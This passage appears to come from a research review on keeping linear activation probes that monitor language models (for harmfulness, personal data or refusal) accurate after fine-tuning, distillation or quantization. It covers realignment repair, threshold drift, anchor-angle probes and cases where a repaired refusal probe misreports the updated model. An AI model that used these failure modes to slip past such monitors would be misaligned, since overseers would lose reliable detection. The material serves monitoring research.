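In Duan's repair test, 105 of 216 combinations needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. But average AUROC returned to about its level before the update. It was 0.853 to 0.861 for the personal-information probes (0.855 before) and 0.954 to 0.958 for the harmfulness probes (0.951 before). Random rotations and mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse.

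#### Limits of the repair

As with the image networks, a repaired probe can't beat the best linear probe on the new activations. On the coding-reward model, a refitted probe reached 0.792, so that is roughly the limit for a repaired one. A repaired probe also can't recover the words that Pythia-160M forgot.

Realignment also fails if the fitting prompts don't cover the concept. Suppose harmful prompts differ from harmless ones only along the second coordinate, and the fitting prompts are all harmless and don't vary along it. The data then don't determine how the map should treat that coordinate, so the penalty sets its weights to zero, and the repaired probe gives harmful and harmless prompts the same score. The failure is less abrupt with real prompts, because they vary in every direction to some degree.

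Pairing fails when the two models receive different input. If an update changes the tokenizer or the chat template, the last token may play a different role in each model, and the map would match activations that have different meanings.

The most serious limit concerns probes that detect something about the model itself, such as whether it is about to refuse. If fine-tuning has made the model comply with prompts it used to refuse, the procedure fits the new activations for those prompts to old ones that indicate a refusal. The better the fit, the more closely the probe's output matches what the old model would have done, even though the new model behaves differently. Probes for whether a request is harmful avoid this problem because the answer doesn't depend on the model, so the old scores are a sensible target for the map.

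Realigning a probe can preserve its ranking of examples but leave its threshold wrong. In Shire and Kim's experiments, the realigned probes were never stale by Duan's criteria, but their false-alarm rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the penalised map and in 13 of 27 with a rotation.

Regression could cause this, because predicted values vary less than the values they predict. If a map explains 80% of the variance of the old scores, the standard deviation of the repaired scores is $\sqrt{0.8} = 89\%$ of the original. A threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts would then flag about 0.5%. A rotation doesn't shrink the activations, which could explain its better results, but Shire and Kim don't test this explanation.

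They also describe a concurrent study of Olmo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B in which realignment closed much of the gap to a refitted probe, but sometimes fell short of it or did worse than the unrepaired probe. The repair therefore may not always work, even though it did in every case Duan tested.

#### Probes that use angles between examples

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes each input by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors, and fits the probe to these angles. After each update, one runs the anchors through the new model once, which requires no labels, and can then apply the old probe to the new angles without fitting a map.

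A rotation leaves every angle unchanged, so it can't harm a probe that uses only angles, even if each layer rotates differently, but a shift or an uneven stretch does change the angles. These probes held up better than standard ones after model updates, though they can still fail even when the concept is still decodable. Someone who already has an ordinary probe would need to fit a new one to the angles on the old model's labelled data.

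### How close these updates come to continued pretraining

Quantization involves no training. LoRA changes the weights only within a few directions and is usually used to train on one kind of task, while reinforcement learning optimises a reward rather than text prediction. Results from these updates are therefore weak evidence of how continued pretraining would affect an old probe.

Instruction tuning and distillation are somewhat closer to pretraining because they train a model to predict text. The distillation dataset was large, but its long reasoning traces are far less varied than a pretraining corpus. The harmfulness probes in Tsatsos still worked after distillation, which is encouraging, but this result covers only one broad concept and one distillation recipe.

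Shire and Kim include one update between pretrained models, from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.916, but the share of harmless prompts it flagged roughly tripled. If Meta trained the newer version from the older one, which Shire and Kim don't establish, this is the closest example among full-sized models. The release also changed some of the model's settings.

Only Dingeto continued training with the original objective under controlled conditions. Old probes failed quickly, apparently in very small networks trained only on template stories. On Pythia-160M, which was trained on real web text, Dingeto refitted the probes at every checkpoint, so the experiment shows what information the model kept but not whether an old probe could still have found it.
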